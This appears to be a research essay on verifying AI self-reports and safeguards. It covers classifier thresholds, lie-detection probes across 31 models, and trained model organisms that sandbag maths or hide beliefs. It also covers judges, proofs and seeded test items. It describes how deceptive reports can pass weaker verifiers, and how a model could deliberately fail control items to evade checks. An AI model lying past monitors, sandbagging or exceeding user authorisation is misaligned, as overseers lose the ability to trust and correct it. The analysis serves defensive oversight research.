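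These standing rules are also a documented case of an inherited tolerance. Users wrote them to reduce prompts, but if they had stayed in force under auto mode, the most dangerous commands would never have reached the classifier. Anthropic therefore suspends the broadest rules while auto mode is on. They stay in the user's settings and apply again in other modes.

The classifier has its own trade-off between false alarms and misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. The first makes a quick decision and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material and may allow the action.

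| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, so the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40. But it also raised the miss rate about two and a half times on real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. There were only 52 such cases, so both miss rates are rough. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

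Auto mode also has a tolerance, like the margin allowed on a word count. The software stops the agent and prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session. If false alarms were spread evenly, the first stage alone would reach twenty after about 235 harmless actions, and the two stages together after about 5,000. The second stage therefore allows a limit of twenty without constantly interrupting long tasks.

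### Safeguards retuned after release

Companies have also loosened the classifiers that block dangerous requests. When Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology because it feared the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Blocked questions went to the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company had blocked a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless, and expected many false alarms. In August it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which reduced the number of biology questions sent to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests.

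Anthropic moved the boundary to let more questions through, and it also reports that the new classifier is better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. The company checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful content, but it didn't give a miss rate before or after the change. The 85% reduction doesn't measure how many harmful questions get through. If, for example, one diverted question in 1,000 came from somebody planning harm, the classifier could let all of those through and the total would hardly change.

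Customers had pressured Anthropic. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would also bring roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

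Complaints don't always lead to fewer alarms. Anthropic had also limited the help that Fable 5 gave to people developing frontier language models, without showing users when this safeguard was active. After criticism, the company made the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "users may experience more false positives" while the company refined the classifiers.

These safeguards are classifiers that read requests or commands, or people who approve them, and none depends on a self-report. I infer that operators would loosen a check on word counts or confessions for the same reasons. This is plausible because a false alarm disrupts the user or reviewer about as much wherever it comes from.

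### What a looser check can gain

A strict check offers no protection if people turn it off. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false and nurses ignored alarms or inappropriately turned them off. The payroll company Gusto adopted Claude Code's auto mode because constant permission prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

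Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured what is lost by loosening a check. He built a program that inspects an AI agent's shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, before they run. It checks the syntax, whether the named tool exists, and whether the tool accepts the command's options. All its false alarms came from valid options that it had failed to find in a tool's documentation, so the capability gap here was in the program itself.

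| Version of the check | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All options | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| Only options written out in full | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| All options except one ambiguous kind | 95.8% | 7.0% |
| Syntax and tool names only | 50.0% | 0% |

Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are invalid. Over 10,000 commands, the stricter check would wrongly flag about 990 valid commands and catch about 96 of the 100 invalid ones. The looser check, which covers only the options written out in full, would wrongly flag about 228 and catch about 74. The looser check would catch more in total if the stricter one annoyed so many users that fewer than 77% of commands went through it (73.5 / 95.8). A loss of that size is plausible, given that a quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

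The third version reduces false alarms by not judging options that have a single dash and several letters. This caused no missed errors on Althoubi's benchmark, but only because the benchmark contained no invalid options of that kind. If an agent made such a mistake in practice, the check would miss it.

A looser check can also make better use of a reviewer's time. Suppose a model counts with 90% accuracy and, in one of every 1,000 replies, misreports three counts on purpose. The table shows the results for 100,000 replies if a reviewer has time to open 1,000 alarms, chosen at random.

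| Tolerance | Dishonest replies that raise an alarm | False alarms | Dishonest replies the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87,754 | 1 |
| 5 | 24 | 1,124 | 21 |

The looser check misses three quarters of the dishonest replies, but the reviewer finds about twenty times as many of them as with the stricter check, because each alarm is far more likely to be real. This advantage disappears if the operator can review every alarm. It also depends on how many counts the model misreports. If the model misreported only one, the looser check would flag fewer than 4% of the dishonest replies.

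### A threshold set by mistake

An operator can weigh these gains and losses only if the threshold produces the error rates it is supposed to. Cooney and colleagues found a case where it did not when they re-implemented a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to score each token of a reply for signs of deception, then averages the scores. In one test, it had reportedly caught 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary ones.

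A researcher sets such a threshold by averaging the token scores within each ordinary reply and finding the value that only 1% of those averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and found the value that 1% of token scores exceeded. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe's detection rate for deceptive replies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

The correction lowered the detection rate, so it must have raised the threshold. The original threshold therefore flagged more than 1% of the ordinary replies, and the higher detection rate was partly a result of allowing those extra false alarms.

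Differences in reply length can produce such a result. Suppose 98 replies of 500 tokens score low throughout and two replies of 10 tokens score high. Only 20 of the 49,020 tokens score high, so the threshold that 1% of all tokens exceed lies among the low scores. Both short replies are above it, so the false-alarm rate is 2% of replies.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that their thresholds were unstable, and that a small change, such as reading a different layer of the network, could greatly alter the detection rate. Changing the wording of a question can have a similar effect. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads a model's activity while the model answers whether it lied in its last message, and set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on lies and on honest replies. When they instead asked whether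 the model had been honest, the median across models fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, but for DeepSeek-V3.2 balanced accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73.

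## Do these checks become easier or harder to exploit as models improve?

A more capable model makes fewer honest mistakes in its self-reports, so it sets off fewer false alarms. But it may also be better at writing a false report that the verifier believes. The outcome depends on three quantities that needn't change together:

- The **honest error rate** is 1 − p, where p is the model's reporting accuracy.
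- The **pass rate** is the chance that a deliberately false report raises no alarm.
- The **verifier's skill** is how well the verifier tells true reports from false ones.

When a report can be recomputed and the tolerance is 0, a false report never passes, however capable the model is. In the strict word-count check, for example, any figure that differs from the program's count raises the alarm. Greater capability reduces false alarms because the model makes fewer honest errors. A model that counts each sentence's words correctly 99.9% of the time would set off a false alarm on 2% of its honest twenty-sentence replies, compared with 0.2% at 99.99%. A more capable model is also less likely to state the right number by accident when it tries to lie.

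This protection covers only the counts, not the rest of the text, and it disappears if the operator accepts a few mismatches.

No program can determine whether a critique, a confidence figure or a confession is true, so the pass rate can rise as models become more capable. Suppose 100 of 10,000 replies break a rule, the model denies every violation, and a second model decides which denials to accept. The rates in this table are invented.

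| | False alarms on honest replies | Pass rate | Violations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 10% | 40% | 60 | 990 | 5.7% |
| Stronger model, same verifier | 1% | 90% | 10 | 99 | 9.2% |
| Stronger model, better verifier | 1% | 40% | 60 | 99 | 37.7% |

If the operator upgrades only the model, missed violations rise from 40 to 90. The alarms also become rarer and more credible, so an operator who judges the check by its alarms would think it had improved.

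When a check relies on the confidence a model reports, the pass rate is high from the start, because a gate set at 90% releases any answer the model labels 95%, whatever the model's real estimate is.

### Who might exploit a check

A model can learn to exploit a check without planning to, if training rewards it for passing. Suppose a lie gets g more reward than the truth if it passes, and h less if the verifier catches it. Lying then gets more reward on average when the verifier's catch rate is below g / (g + h). If g and h are equal, the verifier has to catch more than half of the lies for honesty to get more reward.

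*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes training of this kind. Reviewers strongly marked down lies that a detector flagged, but the training data favoured unflagged lies over truthful answers. With one reinforcement learning method, the model's tendency to lie rose sharply as the detector's catch rate fell. Accepting more false alarms raised the catch rate, from about 68% when the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest answers to about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. A threshold chosen to avoid flagging honest answers can therefore affect how honest the model becomes.

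A user might forge a mark to make a text look as if a particular model wrote it. Better instruction-following made the marks in ICWBench more reliable, but it would also help a forger who had learned the secret pattern.

A developer might choose a threshold that makes its model or its detector look good. If the model often makes honest errors, the developer can defend a loose threshold. That defense weakens as errors become rarer, but outsiders can challenge it only if they know the error rate.

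### Lie detectors on 31 models

Lie detectors try to supply what a verifier otherwise lacks, evidence about what the model believes. Cooney and colleagues tested whether four of them work better or worse on more capable models:

- **The reasoning judge** is a second model, GPT-5.5 Pro, that reads the first model's answer and its written reasoning. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as an alarm.
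- **The Apollo probe** is the corrected version of the deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** is the researchers' own probe, which reads the model's activity as it answers whether it lied. The answer itself can be false.
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. It looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

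The researchers set the thresholds of the last three detectors so that each flagged 1% of ordinary replies. They asked 31 open-weight models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, trivia questions under prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. The test set had about 5,000 examples and 64 prompts of each kind. It included only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which suggests it knew the answers. Half of the prompts that encouraged lying also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

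All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and an index of general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 across detectors. Individual models often departed from the trend, as this selection shows. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Capability index | Reasoning judge | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Unrelated questions |
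|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GLM-4.7 | 42 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 4B | 14 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

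Cooney and colleagues suggest that models represent internally whether they are being honest, and that detectors can read this more easily in more capable models. The judge's results probably also have a simpler explanation. Part of its improvement may come from having reasoning to read. It scored 0.60 or less only on Llama 3.3 70B and older Gemma models, which don't write out their reasoning before they answer. It scored 0.85 on Qwen3 4B, which has the same capability score as Llama but can reason in writing first.

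Even the better scores are too low for an operator to trust a single alarm. If 1 answer in 1,000 were a lie, only about 1% of the alarms from a detector with 91% accuracy would be real.

### The same detectors on models trained to lie

A model that lies because its prompt told it to has that instruction in its context. Operators worry more about a model that learned to lie in training. To test that case, Cooney and colleagues made 13 model organisms from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some acted on a belief about the user's gender but denied having one. Others deliberately failed maths questions in English or invented citations in answers about AI safety.

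For each hidden behaviour, the researchers wrote a prompt that described it and had the original model answer about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model lightly edited the answers to make them consistent. The researchers then trained the model on the answers without the prompt. They kept only examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, so that a denial would be a lie rather than a reflex.

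The models' beliefs also affected how they handled new tasks. When a user asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, a model that believed the user was female chose the feminine forms. In 60% of such tasks, the Qwen 3.5 versions acted on the gender they had learned, and the Qwen 3.6 versions did so in 78%. On 94% of new maths questions, the models that underperformed in maths reasoned about doing so.

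The researchers then asked the models directly about their hidden behaviours, and about others that they didn't have. The three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse than on prompted lies by the same original models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
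| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the decline seems to come from the thresholds. The Apollo probe gave a lie a higher score than an honest answer about 75% of the time, so its scores still contained useful information. Its verdicts were barely better than chance because the threshold, set on ordinary replies, was wrong for these models.

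To test whether training had caused the rest of the decline, the researchers prompted the original Qwen 3.5 27B to keep the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still scored about 0.5, so they can't detect this kind of lie whether it comes from a prompt or from training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training made the lie harder for it to detect.

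The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained models. This was also a decline, from 0.95 and 0.97 on prompted lies by the two original models, but the judge remained useful. The test design helped it, because the judge reads the model's reasoning and the researchers had selected training examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They also never told any model to avoid revealing its belief in its reasoning. The judge would have much less evidence if a model's reasoning didn't mention its hidden belief.

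This experiment can't show whether trained lies become easier to detect as models improve, because all 13 model organisms came from two similar models of the same size. The trend across 31 models applies only to prompted lies. The trained models also learned from answers produced by prompting, so they may resemble prompted liars more than a model that learned to lie in some other way would.

### Does a model get better at checking itself?

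When the checked model is also the critic, its growing skill might improve the verifier automatically. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this by having models answer each question 128 times and judge their own answers. They measured how much accuracy improved when only the best-rated answers were kept:

- gap = accuracy of the kept answers − accuracy of all answers;
- relative gap = gap / (1 − accuracy of all answers).

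The relative gap accounts for how much room a model has to improve. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time and filtering raises this to 95%, the gap is 5 percentage points and the relative gap is 50%. If a model goes from 99% to 99.5%, the gap is half a percentage point, but the relative gap is still 50%.

On maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from checking their answers. For larger models, with some ways of asking for a verdict, checking removed a share of errors that grew steadily with the computing power used in training. The gain in percentage points of accuracy showed no such trend.

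The researchers also varied the solver and the critic separately. A stronger critic improved the results for a given solver. A stronger solver's errors were harder to detect, so a given critic improved its results less. An operator who upgrades the checked model but keeps the old verifier may therefore find that the verifier helps less.

The benefit also depended on the task. On trivia questions, filtering changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, even for a model with 72 billion parameters. On Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited, although checking a solution is much easier in theory than finding one. Filtering raised the share of small puzzles that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 solved from 8.8% to 25.8%, but smaller versions gained almost nothing.

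Later results for newer models are less favourable. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Models that were better at solving the tasks were more likely to approve their own wrong answers, and they gained no more from checking themselves than weaker models did. They were better at checking models from other families.

Lu and colleagues attribute the difference from *Mind the Gap* to the age of the models. Newer reasoning models often check their work while solving a problem, so a separate check finds less to correct. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The two studies also measured different things. Lu and colleagues measured the gain in percentage points, and *Mind the Gap* had found no trend in that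 measure either.

A model can be better at checking an answer that somebody else supplies than at producing the answer itself. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught eight open models invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise a correct fact before they could state it themselves. After further training on unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to recognise it for longer than the ability to state it, especially the larger models. With enough exposure to a fact, most models could do both equally well.

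The same pattern appeared in frontier models. GPT-5.4 was right about half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. It accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people proposed different scores and one was right, it would accept the right one and reject the other about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88). More reasoning effort didn't close the gap between recalling scores and checking them, and the gap was wider in the smaller models that developers distil from larger ones.

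After Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a changed answer to a factual question, the models made a new kind of error: they stated the new answer but still approved the old one as well. A critic with this fault would approve outdated claims that it would not write itself.

Size alone doesn't predict how well a model checks itself. In Phalod's tests on school science questions, the self-check's AUROC rose from 0.765 for Qwen2.5 1.5B to 0.886 for the 7B version, but it was 0.463, slightly worse than chance, for a DeepSeek reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. That model answered only 28% of the questions correctly, because the test scored the answer options directly without letting it reason first. Phalod doesn't claim a general rule from these results.

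Training on self-checked answers has similarly uneven benefits across model sizes. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3 on answers they had generated and approved themselves. The smallest model (0.6B) gained 3.2 points in maths and 4.4 in science, while the 8B model gained 4.6 in maths and 2.7 in science. An operator therefore can't assume that a stronger model will judge its own work better, and has to measure this on the task in question.

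### The case for optimism

Optimists expect honest reporting to get easier, which would let operators tighten their checks. This is clearly right for recomputable reports.

Optimists about confessions can cite Barak and colleagues' argument that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward, and their word-count experiment, in which confessions improved. The researchers also found that confessions work for models that write no reasoning, which matters because the detector that did best on trained lies has to read the model's reasoning.

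Optimists can also point to the trend across 31 models. If more capable models represent their own honesty more clearly, developers may be able to build better detectors as models improve.

### The case for pessimism

Pessimists reply that competence helps a model write both honest and dishonest reports. A judge can easily check an admission, but to check a denial it has to search the whole answer, which may be as hard as the original task. The more competent the model is relative to the judge, the more likely a false denial is to pass.

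Suppose a model knows it broke a rule, and the judge accepts 95% of true admissions. If an accepted report earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, admitting the violation earns more on average only if the judge catches more than 5% of false denials. That is easy when the violation is obvious, but may be impossible when it is subtle and the judge is much weaker than the model. The judge is also more likely to misunderstand and reject a true admission of subtle misconduct, which raises the share of false denials it must catch.

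The developer can respond by penalizing detected denials more heavily. If the model loses nine points for a detected denial instead of earning nothing, admitting earns more points on average once the judge catches more than 0.5% of false denials. But the judge will sometimes reject true denials too, so a heavy penalty also encourages an innocent model that is unsure of itself to confess. The developer could instead give the judge more computing time than the model, which might reduce both kinds of error.

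Pessimists also worry that if the judge believes a false report, training will reward the model as if the report were true. Random mistakes by the judge may largely cancel out, but consistent ones push the model in the same direction each time. The lie-detector training described above shows that this can happen with a weak detector, though it doesn't show that a strong one would fail.

The two positions are compatible for many present uses. A judge can be good enough to make a model admit that it ignored a word limit or cheated on a programming test, and still be too weak to make a much more capable model admit something the judge can't understand. Whether these checks become easier to exploit depends on how small developers can keep the difference in skill between model and judge.

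### What evidence would separate them

One useful experiment would train models of several sizes to confess, each with several judges of different strength. The developer would plant faults in the tasks so that it knew the truth without relying on a judge. False denials should stay rare even when the model is much stronger than its judge if the optimists are right, but become more common as that difference grows if the pessimists are right. Barak and colleagues used one weak judge in their word-count experiment and say they want to test confessions at a larger scale.

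Researchers could also build the same model organisms from models of many sizes, to see whether the trend for prompted lies holds for lies that models are trained to tell. They would need to report the rate of false alarms on honest answers separately from the share of lies that pass, since the average of the two could fall even as more lies passed.

The hardest test would be to train model organisms against the detectors. Cooney and colleagues did not do this but call it an important next step. If detectors still worked after that training, and worked better on larger models, the optimistic position would be much stronger. If they worked only on models that had never trained against them, their scores would be weak evidence of how well they work on a model that a developer had rewarded for passing the check.

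A capable model may recognise such a test and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Researchers also need independent evidence that a model is lying, so they can test detectors only on lies they can already identify by other means. Those lies may be easier to detect than the ones operators most need to catch.

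## How can a check be made to depend less on the model's competence?

Some remedies take a job away from the model. Others leave the job with the model but measure how well it performs, so that the verifier can allow for its mistakes.

### Computing the fact outside the model

The simplest remedy is to use ordinary software for the task instead of the model. A program can count the words, so the model's counting errors no longer matter. A program can also compute a hash, and a developer's software can add a watermark as it picks each token.

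This usually takes very little time. The program that Althoubi built to inspect an agent's shell commands takes about 2.5 milliseconds per command. All its false alarms come from the test of options, so he proposes a gate in which that test only issues a warning, while the tests of syntax and tool names can block a command. The gate gives a needless warning on 7% of valid commands but never blocks a valid command.

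A program can only check what somebody has defined exactly. Althoubi's program tests whether a command can run as written, so it would pass a valid command that deletes the wrong folder. An operator who counts the words with a program also doesn't learn whether the model reports truthfully, which may have been the reason for asking the model.

When the model has to supply information, the operator can ask for it in a form that exposes mistakes. For example, a coding agent that edits a file has to specify where the change goes, either by line number or by quoting the text to be replaced. Althoubi simulated edits to Python files that had changed slightly since the agent read them. When the lines had shifted by one, edits located by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files without raising an error. Edits that had to match a quotation exactly never went to the wrong place, because the software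 rejected them if the text didn't match, but they succeeded in only 17.6% of the trials with altered files. A version that allowed small differences and rejected ambiguous matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

### Asking for a certificate

A program that can't solve a problem may still be able to check a solution. A *certificate* is material that lets a simple program confirm a claim without relying on whoever made it. For example, the factors of a large number certify that it isn't prime.

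*Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (Vyas and Stoev, 2026) applies this idea to engineering and science problems, such as choosing the parts of an electrical filter. A language model proposes a design, and an ordinary program calculates whether the design obeys the relevant equations. If it doesn't, the program reports which requirement failed and by how much, and the model tries again. The result is "certified", "impossible" or "unknown".

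The researchers wrote 50 goals that a design could meet and 25 that no design could. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a design that passed the engine's check for an impossible goal.

| Set-up | False certificates on 25 impossible goals |
|---|---|
| Model alone, not allowed to decline | 7 |
| Model alone, allowed to decline | 2 |
| Engine that accepts figures from the model | 2 |
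| Engine that derives the figures from the goal | 0 |

The third row shows that adding a checker isn't enough. One goal was to confirm that two orbiting bodies, with 36 and 29 times the mass of the sun, had a *chirp mass* of 50. Their chirp mass, which is calculated from the two masses, is 28.1. If the model could enter the masses itself, it could substitute a pair whose chirp mass really was 50, and the engine would certify a correct calculation about the wrong system. In a closer test of three such goals, this happened in 10 of 15 trials.

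Vyas and Stoev propose a "structural contract", which fixes the masses from the goal and has the engine calculate the chirp mass, so the model can't change either. There were no false certificates in 25 trials, but this is weak evidence by itself because the true rate could still be as high as 11%. The design is stronger evidence, since it gives the model no way to enter a false value. The operator still depends on the goal being entered correctly and on the engine's equations describing the physical world well.

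With the engine, Gemini produced certified designs for 44 of the 50 feasible goals, and the weaker Llama 3.3 70B produced them for 33. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers tried only on the impossible goals, never reached a verdict. Vyas and Stoev conclude that the model's capability determines how often the system gives a verdict but not whether the verdict is right.

The verdict "impossible" depends more on the model's competence than certificates do. The system gives this verdict when several different attempts fail for the same reason, so the result depends on which designs the model tries. Gemini labeled one feasible goal impossible.

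### What a proof leaves unchecked

A formal proof is a certificate for a mathematical claim, including a claim about what a program can do. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, because a small proof checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest use of this approach so far. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem to have Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a typical proof is about 600,000 lines long, but people hardly need to review it because the checker does.

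People do need to review what the proofs establish. Anthropic and Theorem started from the test programs that developers already use to feed random data to their libraries. Claude proved that such a program never crashes on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes. But each test program typically uses its library in only one way, so the proof covers only that use.

Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which a valid proof misses a bug. A library function copies the next part of a file, but it limits each copy to the total size of the file when it should use the amount left. If someone reads a 64-byte file in two steps of 40 bytes, the second step runs 16 bytes past the end. The proof still succeeds because the test program calls the function only once.

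The example doesn't show how many of the 123 libraries contain such bugs. As a remedy, Lim and colleagues wrote programs to test 29 libraries by trying every permitted sequence of calls. Proofs about these programs would cover far more but are harder to produce.

A model can also change the claim to make it easier to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a model that had to formalise a false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model made x a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in stressing the limits of automatic proofs, but anyone can check this example.

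If the checked model writes both the claim and the proof, the operator is again relying on a self-report. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude made mistakes that people could easily overlook in the definitions its proofs relied on. It recommends writing those definitions by hand and using the model only for the proofs.

The proof checker can have faults too. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker for proofs about small programs that run inside an operating system's kernel. Its developers proved that it accepts only valid proofs, then ran it on about 64 million deliberately altered certificates without a crash. The same test exposed faults in an existing checker, including some that could let an input halt the machine under certain settings.

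### Measuring competence first

Nobody knows how to write a certificate showing that a critique has found every fault or that a confession is complete. But the operator can measure how often the model gets such reports right. The operator can do this by mixing *seeded items*, which are test items with known answers, into the model's ordinary work. To test critiques, the operator needs some answers with planted faults and some that are sound. To test word counts, the operator can use ordinary sentences, as long as the model has no target length that would give it a reason to misreport.

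Suppose a model counts 196 of 200 seeded sentences correctly. Its estimated reporting accuracy is 98%, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Here p̂ is the measured accuracy (0.98), n is the number of items (200), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is a range from 95.0% to 99.2%. The false-alarm rate of the twenty-sentence check varies widely across this range.

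| True accuracy | False alarms, no mistakes allowed | False alarms, two mistakes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 95.0% | 64.4% | 7.7% |
| 98.0% | 33.2% | 0.7% |
| 99.2% | 14.5% | 0.05% |

An operator who relied on the estimate of 98% accuracy would tolerate two mistakes and expect false alarms on fewer than 1% of honest replies. If the true accuracy were 95.0%, the false alarm rate would be about eleven times as high, but tolerating three mistakes would keep it below 2%. Even a model that counts 200 sentences correctly could have an error rate of 1.5%, enough to cause false alarms on 26% of honest replies in the strict check.

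The formula assumes independent errors. If the 200 sentences came in ten replies of twenty each, and errors within a reply had a correlation of 0.1, they would be only as informative as 69 independent sentences. It is better to spread the seeded items over many replies, or to measure directly how many whole replies pass.

Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, warn that such estimates apply only to inputs like those in the test. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 judged 100 plans for rearranging blocks. It rejected only one of the 55 valid plans but accepted 38 of the 45 invalid ones. If the test had contained only valid plans, GPT-4 would have looked like an excellent judge.

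The operator should also score the model's first answer, before other software helps correct it. In the same experiment, 40 of GPT-4's 100 first plans were valid. After a separate program pointed out the errors and GPT-4 revised its plans, 88 were valid, but that figure measures GPT-4 and the program together.

Seeded items cost money to prepare and take up some of the model's time. They also depend on the model making an honest effort. A model that recognised them could make mistakes on purpose, which would persuade the operator to tolerate more mistakes later.

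### A verdict for checks that fail

Seeded items can also show when a particular check hasn't worked. The verifier adds a few control items to each check, and if the model gets them wrong, the verifier records "check not completed" instead of a pass or a fail. Similarly, a home pregnancy test result is invalid if the control line doesn't appear.

In the earlier example, there were 900 honest replies in English, with 99.9% accuracy per count, and 100 in Tamil, with 90% accuracy. The strict check raised 106 false alarms. Suppose the verifier also asks for the length of ten control sentences in the same language, and treats the check as not completed if the model gets any of them wrong. The false alarms fall to 48, and 74 checks aren't completed, 65 of them in Tamil. The operator can then see that the check works badly in Tamil, and fewer Tamil speakers come under suspicion.

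The operator still has to decide what to do with the 74 replies. If the software releases them, a deceptive model can escape the check by failing the control items on purpose. If the software blocks them, users are no better off than with a false alarm. The third verdict is most useful when it leads to a different kind of check, such as counting the words with a program or having a person read the reply.

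Vyas and Stoev argue that people can recover when a system gives no answer, but not when it issues a false certificate. This is true of a design that nobody will build until the engine has certified it, but not of a monitor that runs after an agent has already sent an email, because a check that doesn't finish may leave a violation undetected.

### Refitting the threshold

A tolerance chosen for one model can let a more accurate successor lie undetected, as the example of five accepted miscounts showed. To prevent this, the operator can repeat the same procedure for every new model:

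1. Run the seeded items on the new model, separately for each language and type of text.
2. Calculate the range for its accuracy and take the lower end.
3. Choose the smallest tolerance that keeps the false-alarm rate acceptable at that accuracy.
4. Cancel the setting when the model, the prompt or the verifier changes.

Step 3 protects honest replies, but it also means the operator needs more evidence to justify a stricter check. This table shows how many seeded counts a model must get right, without a mistake, to establish with 95% confidence that at most 1% of honest twenty-sentence replies will raise an alarm.

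| Mistakes allowed per reply | Seeded counts needed, all correct |
|---|---|
| 3 | about 70 |
| 2 | about 130 |
| 1 | about 390 |
| 0 | about 6,000 |

Lowering the tolerance from three to one takes a few hundred more sentences, which a program can mark in seconds. Lowering it to zero takes more. An operator who can't run 6,000 sentences could start with a tolerance of one and tighten the check as results from ordinary use accumulate.

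Operators may have to build this procedure themselves. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, reviewed 14 software frameworks for training models by reinforcement learning. Five had a mechanism for deciding which version of a model to accept, but none had one for checking whether a new version behaved worse in ways that capability scores might hide.

A company that rents a model over the internet may not know when the provider has changed it. The company can keep a small share of seeded items in its daily traffic and give recent results more weight than old ones. Samani and Atkeson point out that engineers have long used such methods for components whose reliability changes over time, such as noisy sensors.

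### Combining several checkers

An operator can also use n checkers and raise an alarm only if at least k of them flag an output. If each checker flags it with probability q, and they judge independently, the probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n.

For faulty outputs, q is the share that one checker catches, and for sound outputs, it is the share that one checker wrongly flags. Raising k reduces false alarms but increases misses.

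The table applies this rule to the earlier critic, which catches 60% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. In the last two columns, the checkers all give the same verdict 56% of the time and judge independently otherwise. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.56, the value Hossain and colleagues measured among three frontier models.

| Flags needed for an alarm | Caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Caught, correlated | False alarms, correlated |
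|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 68% | 5.8% | 64% | 13.7% |
| 8 of 15 | 79% | 0.4% | 68% | 11.4% |

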